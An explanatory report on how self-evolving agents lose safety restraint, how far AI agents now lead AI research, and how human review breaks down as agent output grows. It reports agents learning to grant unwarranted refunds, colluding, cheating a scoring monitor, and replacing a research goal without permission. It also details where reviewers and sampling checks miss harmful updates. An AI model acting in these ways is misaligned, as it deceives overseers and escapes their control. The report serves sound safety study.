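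Some of the increase in unsafe responses comes from greater competence rather than a loss of restraint. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On a benchmark of household tasks, 39 percent of such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 occurred because the memory helped the agent get the output format right. The agent had previously failed at the harmful task because of formatting errors rather than refusal. In most cases, though, the memory supplied a routine such as "open, then place", or an action, such as lighting a fire, that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Retrieving more memories made GPT-4o less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

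### The agent that gave refunds

An agent can also learn a bad policy from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a new request, six past experiences (three successes and three failures), and the success rate of each available action. The records made an unsuitable action look like the best way to get a high satisfaction score.

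The service agent, whose records associated refunds with high ratings, issued a refund when a customer asked what the exchange policy was. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot, because this had pleased earlier patients. Claude Sonnet 4 advised the patient to go to hospital, even though that advice had received poor ratings.

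None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the records. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose badly in 39 of the 40 cases in one run, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and GPT-5 in 14. GPT-5 chose badly in eight of the ten customer service cases but in none of the sales or finance cases. Shao and colleagues think obvious danger or illegality triggers a model's safety training, while an unnecessary refund does not. A language model judged the responses, and human judges disagreed with it on at most two of each model's 40 responses.

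The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the test shows how models respond to misleading experience but not how often an agent would acquire it. In a second experiment, an agent accumulated experience over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request, and that it then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

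It is worrying that one lucky refund was enough to change the policy, but the result comes from a single agent (Qwen2.5-72B) tested on ten requests at a time. The simulated customers may also have been unusually likely to reward bad behaviour. One published evaluator prompt gives a high score only if a sales representative lies about a drone's features, so an agent that learns to lie from such feedback is responding correctly to a bad evaluator.

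### Tools

Shao and colleagues tested self-made tools by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was ordinary, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and store a tool for it. The second carried a risk. For example, an archive can contain file paths that lead out of the folder, so a careless unpacking tool may overwrite system files. On average, eight models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases, ranging from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 percent for GPT-4o. The stored tool was faulty in a little over half of the unsafe cases. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check when using it.

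Another agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, which was adequate for that job. The agent later used the same tool on medical records, and it left in ages and postal codes that someone could use to identify the patients. The tool had not changed between the two jobs, so a check when the agent stored it could easily have missed the problem.

Models write insecure code even without stored tools, and the experiment didn't measure how often agents would have failed if they had started the second task from scratch. These figures therefore don't show how much the stored tools contributed to the failures. The prompt also encouraged haste by offering agents a fictitious million dollars for a correct solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the eight models judged, and it came out as the safest. Human judges mostly agreed with its verdicts on GPT-4o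 and Qwen3-235B, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.82, but they didn't check its verdicts on itself.

Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 altered versions, and asked six models to package each one as a tool. Qwen3-235B refused most often, at 7.3 percent of the time, while GPT-4o refused only one of the 371. The low refusal rates were probably due largely to the instructions, which told the models to rely mainly on the project's description and treat the code as reference material. The mistake is still realistic, since people often install software the same way.

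### Workflows

AFlow automatically searches for better workflows. Shao and colleagues started it with a workflow that made a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and ran it for 20 rounds on short programming problems. Accuracy on those problems rose from 81.6 to 93.3 percent. On requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

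The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions independently and had the model select one. When the request was for malware, the model tended to select the more complete answer. In one example, it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

A rough calculation shows how far this alone could go. Suppose each of the three attempts is a refusal with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the selection step picks a refusal only if there is nothing else. The agent then refuses with probability

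0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 percent, close to the 5.6 percent that Shao and colleagues measured. The close match is partly luck, because three attempts at the same request are not really independent. But it shows that a workflow can lose most of its refusals without any single call to the model becoming less careful.

### What the updates reward

In all these systems, the designers want an update rule that makes the total

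u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

as large as possible, where uᵢ is usually a measure of how well the agent performs on task i. If all n tasks are harmless, a correct refusal never adds anything to the total. With its memories, SE-Agent solved 60 percent of a set of 50 programming problems instead of 46 percent, and it refused 54 percent of the malware requests instead of 99 percent. Its evaluator registered only the first change. Nothing in the update opposed the second, so restraint could disappear as a side effect of whatever helped with the programming.

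This explains why restraint isn't protected, but not why it declines. The memory studies suggest that it declines because records of successful work are examples of carrying tasks through to the end, and a model that reads enough of them becomes more inclined to carry on. For weight updates, Shao and colleagues point to research suggesting that safety training is shallow, so later training on something else easily overwrites it.

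*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, says an update should have to pass two separate tests. The change must have been useful on the tasks so far, and the agent must have permission to use it more widely. Success at the first task is evidence only of usefulness. The tool for customer records was useful and properly made, but it became unsafe when the agent used it on a different kind of data.

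Chen and colleagues suggest that selecting changes by usefulness may cause drift, but they do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict, and the results don't show that they do. A change that made SE-Agent refuse more often left its score on the programming problems unchanged at 60 percent.

### Mitigations

That change was a short instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently in the current situation. Shao and colleagues tried similarly simple remedies for most of the problems they found. For the self-trained 7B base model, they added a round of safety training with 1,000 pairs of answers. For the workflow, they gave the selection step an instruction to avoid unsafe solutions. The first row of the table shows the percentage of safe answers, and the other two show the percentage of refusals.

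| Update | Before | After | With the remedy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B base model) | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 | 72 |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 28 |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 24 |

The safety training appears to work best, but there were only 4.5 points to recover, and the improvement was 13 answers out of 400. It also relies on people to provide the safety data. In the refund experiments, the instruction about memories lowered the average rate of bad choices from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

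For tools from the internet, telling the models to assess a project's safety before using it raised refusals from 7.3 to 69.0 percent for Qwen3-235B, and from 2.7 to 68.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So these models could detect most of the malicious code when asked to look for it, though they still accepted almost a third of the projects. For self-made tools, Shao and colleagues suggest an automatic scan when the agent stores a tool and a second check by a model when the agent reuses it. They didn't test this, but the second check is the one that might have caught the problem with the medical records.

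Another remedy is to let the agent remember its refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested this by mixing experience from 50 harmful tasks into the memory. When this experience included refusals, unsafe behaviour rose far less, even if the memory also contained cases in which the agent had carried out a harmful task. However, the agent also began to refuse harmless requests, and its success on ordinary tasks fell noticeably. Remembered refusals seem to make the agent more likely to refuse in general, much as remembered completed tasks make it more likely to act. The agent needs to learn when to refuse and when to act, and adding more examples of either kind won't necessarily teach it that.

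### When breaking a rule pays

In the cases so far, agents lost restraint that their practice had ignored. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines feedback that works against what the agent learned in training. It tests whether alignment, meaning the behaviour that developers trained into a model, survives once a deployed agent finds that another behaviour earns more reward. The deployment is simulated and the weights stay fixed, so the agent learns only from a growing history of actions and rewards in its context.

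In one test, a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved mathematics problems either with a coding tool or by unaided reasoning. Solving a problem with the tool deducted 0.7 units from its score, and unaided reasoning deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool's extra deduction of 0.5 units is therefore worthwhile on a hard problem if the tool raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On an easy problem, it would have to raise the chance by about 42 points, so skipping it is sensible.

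Han and colleagues first trained the model with a bonus for using the tool. It then used the tool on 57 percent of hard problems, and its accuracy on them was 59 percent. After a history of only five easy problems, it used the tool on 17 percent of the hard ones, and its accuracy fell to 45 percent. Without the extra training, the model's accuracy fell from 55 to 50 percent, so the trained model ended up less accurate than the untrained one. Neglecting a tool is much less serious than helping someone write malware, but the result shows that a few recent rewards can quickly outweigh a trained habit.

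A second test had eight copies of a model choose in each round whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent, and if too few did, each colluder lost 20 percent. Those who stayed out kept what they had. With a probability q that the collusion succeeds, joining has the better average result when

1.2q + 0.8(1 − q) > 1

which means when q is above one half. A model trained not to collude has reason to expect that others won't either. One success changes that expectation. In a run where collusion needed four participants, five of the eight agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, after the holdouts had seen it work.

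The same feedback can also restore good behaviour. When collusion needed six or eight participants, early attempts failed and the rate of collusion fell, often to nearly zero. In a third test, groups of agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with each agent assigned a direction in which to push it. Agents that the researchers had trained to keep to their roles did so throughout, while untrained ones and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly gave way. Training can evidently hold in some conditions, so these results don't support a general claim that alignment fails once agents start to learn.

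The newest models in any of these experiments date from 2025. Current models may resist such pressure better, just as GPT-5 resisted the misleading records better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Or they may be more sensitive to it because they are better at learning from context. Only repeated tests on current models can settle this.

### Slow drift and the choice of baseline

The speed of the change matters for detecting it. In the refund experiment, behaviour collapsed within ten rounds. Zhao and colleagues saw unsafe behaviour rise early and stay high in runs of up to 800 steps. When Shao and colleagues repeated Absolute Zero's training and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A 7-point loss, like that of the smaller coding model on HarmBench, would mean a drop of only about a third of a point per test if spread evenly over twenty such tests.

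A developer could easily miss a gradual decline. Suppose an agent refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and loses 1 percentage point with each self-update. The developer tests every version, and an alarm goes off if the refusal rate has fallen by 3 points or more. If the alarm compares each version with the previous one, the difference is always 1 point and the alarm never goes off. After 40 updates, the agent refuses 55 percent, about the same as SE-Agent with its memories. Comparing each version with the original would set off the alarm at the third update, when the total loss reaches 3 points.

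Comparing a version with the original also catches a sudden collapse, so it is the better choice if only one comparison is made. Comparing it with the previous version still helps identify which update caused the damage.

Both need a large enough test. With 160 requests and a refusal rate near 95 percent, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points. An alarm set at 3 points would then go off in roughly one comparison out of nine even if the agent had not changed, and the developer would soon learn to ignore it. With 1,500 requests, the standard error is about 0.8 points and false alarms become rare. The original should be measured especially carefully, because an error in its score affects every later comparison.

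Developers sometimes have good reasons to replace the baseline, for example when the agent gets a new job in which some former refusals would be mistakes. After each replacement, the agent can lose another few points unnoticed. If every release contains two updates and becomes the baseline for the next, the agent in the example loses 2 points per release and 20 points over ten releases, again without triggering an alarm. Developers can prevent this by also keeping the first version's score on record.

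An average can also hide large changes in individual categories. SEAgent's overall rate of unsafe completions rose by 16 points, but its rate on phishing websites rose by 53. With more categories like the robot checks, where it improved, the overall rate might hardly have changed. Separate alarms for each kind of harm avoid this problem but need more test requests, since each category has its own random error.

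Restoring an earlier version of an agent after an alarm stops the immediate problem, but it doesn't remove the cause if the agent returns to the same tasks with the same rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore want tests to continue after a repaired agent resumes learning, and to check whether the harmful influence returns through skills or notes derived from it. They found little research that does this.

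## How far agents pursue complex objectives on their own

The agents in these safety tests mostly practised on small jobs, such as a programming problem or a customer's request. Developers now also give agents whole projects. If the instruction for a long project is short, the agent has to make the many decisions that the instruction leaves open.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent a question from a research project whose results were not yet public. The question was how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. (Distribution shift means that a model meets data unlike the data it learned from, as when a hospital's model gets patients from another country.) The question fits in a sentence, but an agent that sets out to answer it has to decide, among other things:

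- which signals might reveal a shift
- whether to test them on real shifts or artificial ones
- which existing detectors to compare them with
- how many experiments to run before believing a result
- whether a failed test means that the idea is wrong or the test was too small
- how to divide the time and money between exploring and writing
- when the answer is good enough
- whether to answer an easier question instead.

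If a project has n decision points, with m sensible options at each, an agent can carry it out in mⁿ ways. With three options, 5 points allow 243 versions of the project, and 20 points allow about 3.5 billion. An instruction that settles 5 of the 20 still leaves about 14 million. Many of these versions would differ only in trivial ways, so the numbers exaggerate the agent's freedom, but they show why it is harder to write instructions that cover larger projects. The person writing the instruction also can't settle everything beforehand, because some choices, such as whether to drop an idea, depend on results that don't exist yet.

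An agent can decide far more on its own when someone gives it a bigger objective, even if its tools and permissions stay the same.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can finish without help comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing.

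METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off where it crosses 50 percent. Such a curve can have the form

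p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon:

t = h / 4^(1/k)

The difference can be large. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Around that time, the most advanced model reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 1 hour and 10 minutes. If both figures belong to the same model, the gap is about tenfold, and k is about 0.6. Anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended should care more about the 80 percent figure, and for many jobs even that is too low. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. (The curve above would put it at 20 seconds, which says more about the curve than about the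 model.)

The estimates are also uncertain. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first set of tasks, and 3 hours and 34 minutes on the larger set that came with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR reports that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. If this is true for GPT-5, its old interval extended more than 50 percent above the original estimate. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistics, and the correction lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent.

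METR now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If an agent solves 75 percent of the 8-hour tasks and there are hardly any longer ones, its estimated horizon depends on how the curve continues beyond the data. It is 50 hours with a slope of k = 0.6 and 27 hours with k = 0.9. The latest model in METR's list of updates, Claude Mythos Preview from May 2026, reached this region, and Anthropic cites its result as "at least" 16 hours. This lower bound is not enough to tell how quickly horizons are growing now.

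The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task. People often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone, a reading METR explicitly rejects. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are also no more difficult than a one-hour task, because the thousandth problem leaves the agent no more to decide than the first.

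Success rates also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only with the last group.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. People have therefore already set the objective and the evaluator, and the agent mainly chooses the method. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the assessment covered the work as a whole rather than only what a program can score. A long time horizon is good evidence that an agent can carry out a long plan, but weaker evidence that it can judge whether the plan is worth carrying out.

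### How much AI research agents lead

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, tries to cover the whole job of AI research. It lists over sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to reporting the findings, and rates how far AI has taken over each one.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
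| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

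In September 2026 Anthropic applied this scale to its own work and published the result as its R&D Automation Index. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 5 the AI would find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a person.

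Subtracting the two shares leaves roughly two thirds of the work at level 3, where people still make the decisions. The rise from under 1 to 26 percent is striking, but its size depends on where the line for "leads" is drawn. If a lot of work was just short of that line in February, a moderate improvement could have moved all of it over within a few months. Level 4 also requires a person to approve the output, and how carefully people do that is a separate question.

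IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records from July and organising them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

Anthropic thus evaluated itself, using its own model as the judge. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Epoch AI also calls its ratings quite subjective.

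OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats this figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

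The same post has a figure that matters more for autonomy. Over six months, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60 percent of such tasks, for example, they succeeded without help at less than 30 percent. The figure doesn't show whether people supplied a missing password or rescued the whole approach. People may also have stepped in where the agent would have managed alone. Interventions count towards the gate ratio only if the agent had to stop and wait for them.

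These results come from OpenAI's own automated classifier, which excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. Outside reviewers can find problems that a company misses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an earlier Anthropic report about Claude Opus 4.6. METR doubted the survey evidence because its own research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

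### Two papers and their original authors

Kirgis and colleagues provide the outside evidence missing from the companies' figures. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent takes on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. One question was the detection problem described above, and the other was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional computing credit, and free use of the web.

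The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but criticised the choice of data and experiments. The agent working on detection tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued in a paper that no detector of this kind could work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

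AI reviewers read the agents' drafts and gave them plenty of warning. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues also tried to settle one decision in advance by requiring 48 hours of exploration before any writing. Another AI agent could waive this requirement if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agent with the persona question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit given to the agents. Written instructions therefore keep a decision with people only if the agent follows them or something enforces them.

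Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the faults were not subtle, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar ones when it attempted the detection question in a different scaffold. It did find a real dataset with a shift, but spent all its money in about two days. Stronger models have since appeared, so the result only describes what agents could do in mid-2026.

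### Research with a score to improve

Agents did much better when people had turned the research question into a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of smaller models. They worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

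Five agents worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of the literature and the others' results, wrote a short paper describing its next method, and submitted the code to an AI monitor. After approval it trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. For each benchmark b, the program computed the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

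closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Progress on each benchmark was measured as the share of the gap to the maximum score that the model closed. For example, a model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1 has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17, so an agent gains little by neglecting one benchmark. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

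For each of the ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, it also beat the best human method, after about six hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after a test, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

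A more informative test of delegation compared 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. An agent that receives a score after every attempt can notice a poor direction and abandon it, so it matters less who chose the first one. The agents in the shadow evaluations received only written criticism and never changed direction in response. Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, though their research questions also differed.

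People had fixed a great deal before the agents started:

- the failures to work on and the models to train
- the benchmarks and the formula for the score
- the time and computing power for each attempt
- a ban on benchmark data and on imitating stronger models
- the test of general abilities and the hidden benchmark.

Monitoring still found agents trying to cheat the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. This exploits the same noise that inflates the winning score in any large search. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the count includes only the cheating that was detected.

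Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to self-improvement, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model from the same company. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent training methods. After about 60 hours, the model it trained scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The 65 percent is probably a little too high, because Sonnet 5 had tried over 50 solutions against the same audit. The score also covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

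*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, in work without reliable benchmarks, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents detect. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made a system safe. In the shadow evaluations, the faults were easy to see, at least for people who had spent months on the same questions, but better-written papers with the same weaknesses would be harder to reject.

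### Which decisions the agents made

In most of these experiments the agents didn't change themselves, so the six learning decisions apply with slightly different meanings. "Practice tasks" here means the data and experiments, and "acceptance" means choosing which result to adopt.

| Decision | Open research questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Ten alignment failures (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
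| Objective | People, but one agent changed it in practice | People |
| Data and experiments | Agent | Agent, within rules |
| Method | Agent | Agent |
| Evaluator | People at the end, AI reviewers along the way | People |
| Acceptance | People | Fixed rule |
| When to stop | Agent, before a deadline | Fixed rule |

Agents routinely choose methods, data and intermediate goals, and sometimes decide when the work is finished. People still choose the objective and what counts as success. This is also true at OpenAI, where staff set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this may understate the agents' influence on the research, because a one-line suggestion can redirect a week of experiments.

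People have less secure control over the objective than it appears from the table. The agent with the detection question concluded that its original goal was impossible and replaced it without permission. The people who had set the goal found out when they read the paper. An agent can change an objective in this way whenever it interprets a vague request or reports on a partial success, so people can't keep control of the objective just by setting it at the start.

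The reasons people still make the remaining decisions may also vary. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic sees "research taste", the judgment of which problems are worth solving, as the main gap. If people make these decisions only because agents are bad at them, the next model could start making them without anyone deciding that it should. But a company can keep the decision to deploy a model, however capable its agents become.

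## How much human review remains practical

If a company leaves decisions about an agent's self-updates to its staff, they must be able to notice when an update needs attention, understand what it will do, and intervene in time. An engineer who notices a strange note in the billing agent's memory has no good reason to delete it without knowing its effect. If working that out takes a month, the engineer will be too late for every task that has loaded the note in the meantime.

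Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. They add that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, call oversight effective when people recognise that something needs a closer look and take that look at the right moment. This standard is sensible because nobody can check everything a fast agent does.

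In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. The delay matters more for a self-update than for a single action because the agent keeps using the update. If an agent saves a bad note that 40 tasks load each day, the note will affect about one task if an engineer finds it within half an hour, but 280 if it takes a week.

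### Approving, supervising and auditing

People can approve each change before it takes effect, or they can watch the agent work and interrupt it if necessary. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, describes this shift from approving to watching as moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". People can also audit the agent by reading its records afterwards and undoing what went wrong.

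Approval can prevent harm altogether, but a person has to spend time on every change. Supervision takes less time, but the person has to notice problems without being alerted. An auditor can take their time and choose what to read, but the update is already in use by then, and deleting it may not undo everything the agent has since built on it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, moving from approval to supervision as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, they do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

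Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, but if experienced users give the agent longer jobs, they also have more chances to interrupt each turn. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how often people stopped something harmful.

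The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow. But the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. All of these figures come from one product, and Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping.

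### Capacity

Suppose a company's agents produce N self-updates a day, a person needs m minutes to review one, and a reviewer works h hours a day. Reviewing every update then takes

R = Nm / (60h)

full-time reviewers. With 500 updates at 10 minutes each, the work comes to about 83 hours a day, or ten to eleven reviewers. If the agents also work at weekends and the people don't, the company needs about fifteen. Eight times as many updates would take over eighty reviewers, even without the weekends. If the company kept its original eleven instead, each update would get about 75 seconds.

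The figure of five hundred a day is invented, but it isn't excessive, since a single model in the template experiment described earlier produced 750 candidate updates in one round.

For evidence on what happens when the volume outgrows the reviewers, the best source so far concerns ordinary software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, with the help of AI, the number of pull requests that each engineer completed. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in.)

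By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The table shows the share of pull requests that received each kind of review.

| Kind of review | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39 | about 21 |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50 | about 50 |
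| Automated AI review | about 19 | about 84 |

Reviewers were about as active in the later period as in the early one, even though they commented on a smaller percentage of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in the early period, there were 310 in the later period. The number that received a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. The number that no person reviewed grew much faster, from about 11 to about 99.

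The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and strongly encouraged their use, so other firms may see a smaller rise in volume.

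A company also can't count on AI-written changes being quicker to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to completion. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI closed without an explicit review.

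### Checking a sample

If reviewing everything is too expensive, people can check a random sample. Suppose 1 update in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers check 5 percent of the 500 updates a day. This takes about four hours a day, or half a reviewer. Over 30 days, the agents produce 15,000 updates, about 15 of them harmful. The chance that the sample contains at least one of these is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

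or 54 percent. On average, the reviewers check 0.75 harmful updates a month, and more than 14 go through unchecked. To raise the chance of checking at least one to 95 percent, they would have to check about 18 percent of all updates, which takes two people.

Random checks are a poor way to stop rare harm, but they work better for common faults. If 1 update in 50 is harmful, and that amounts to 300 harmful updates a month, a 5 percent sample will almost certainly include several. Reviewers who trace the cause of one can also find others.

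The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful update when they see one. If they recognise it with probability d, the chance of catching at least one becomes

1 − (1 − 0.05d)¹⁵

When d is one half, it falls from 54 to 32 percent, so d matters as much as the sample size.

### What reviewers catch

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and approve or reject its commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. They caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If d is 0.136, the sampling scheme has about a 10 percent chance of catching any harmful update in a month.

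Anthropic published this result to justify replacing manual approval with an AI reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Engineers who look after their own systems may be more careful, but Claude Code's real users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Many of those rejections are probably a matter of taste, but people evidently engage with a proposal when they can see what it is for.

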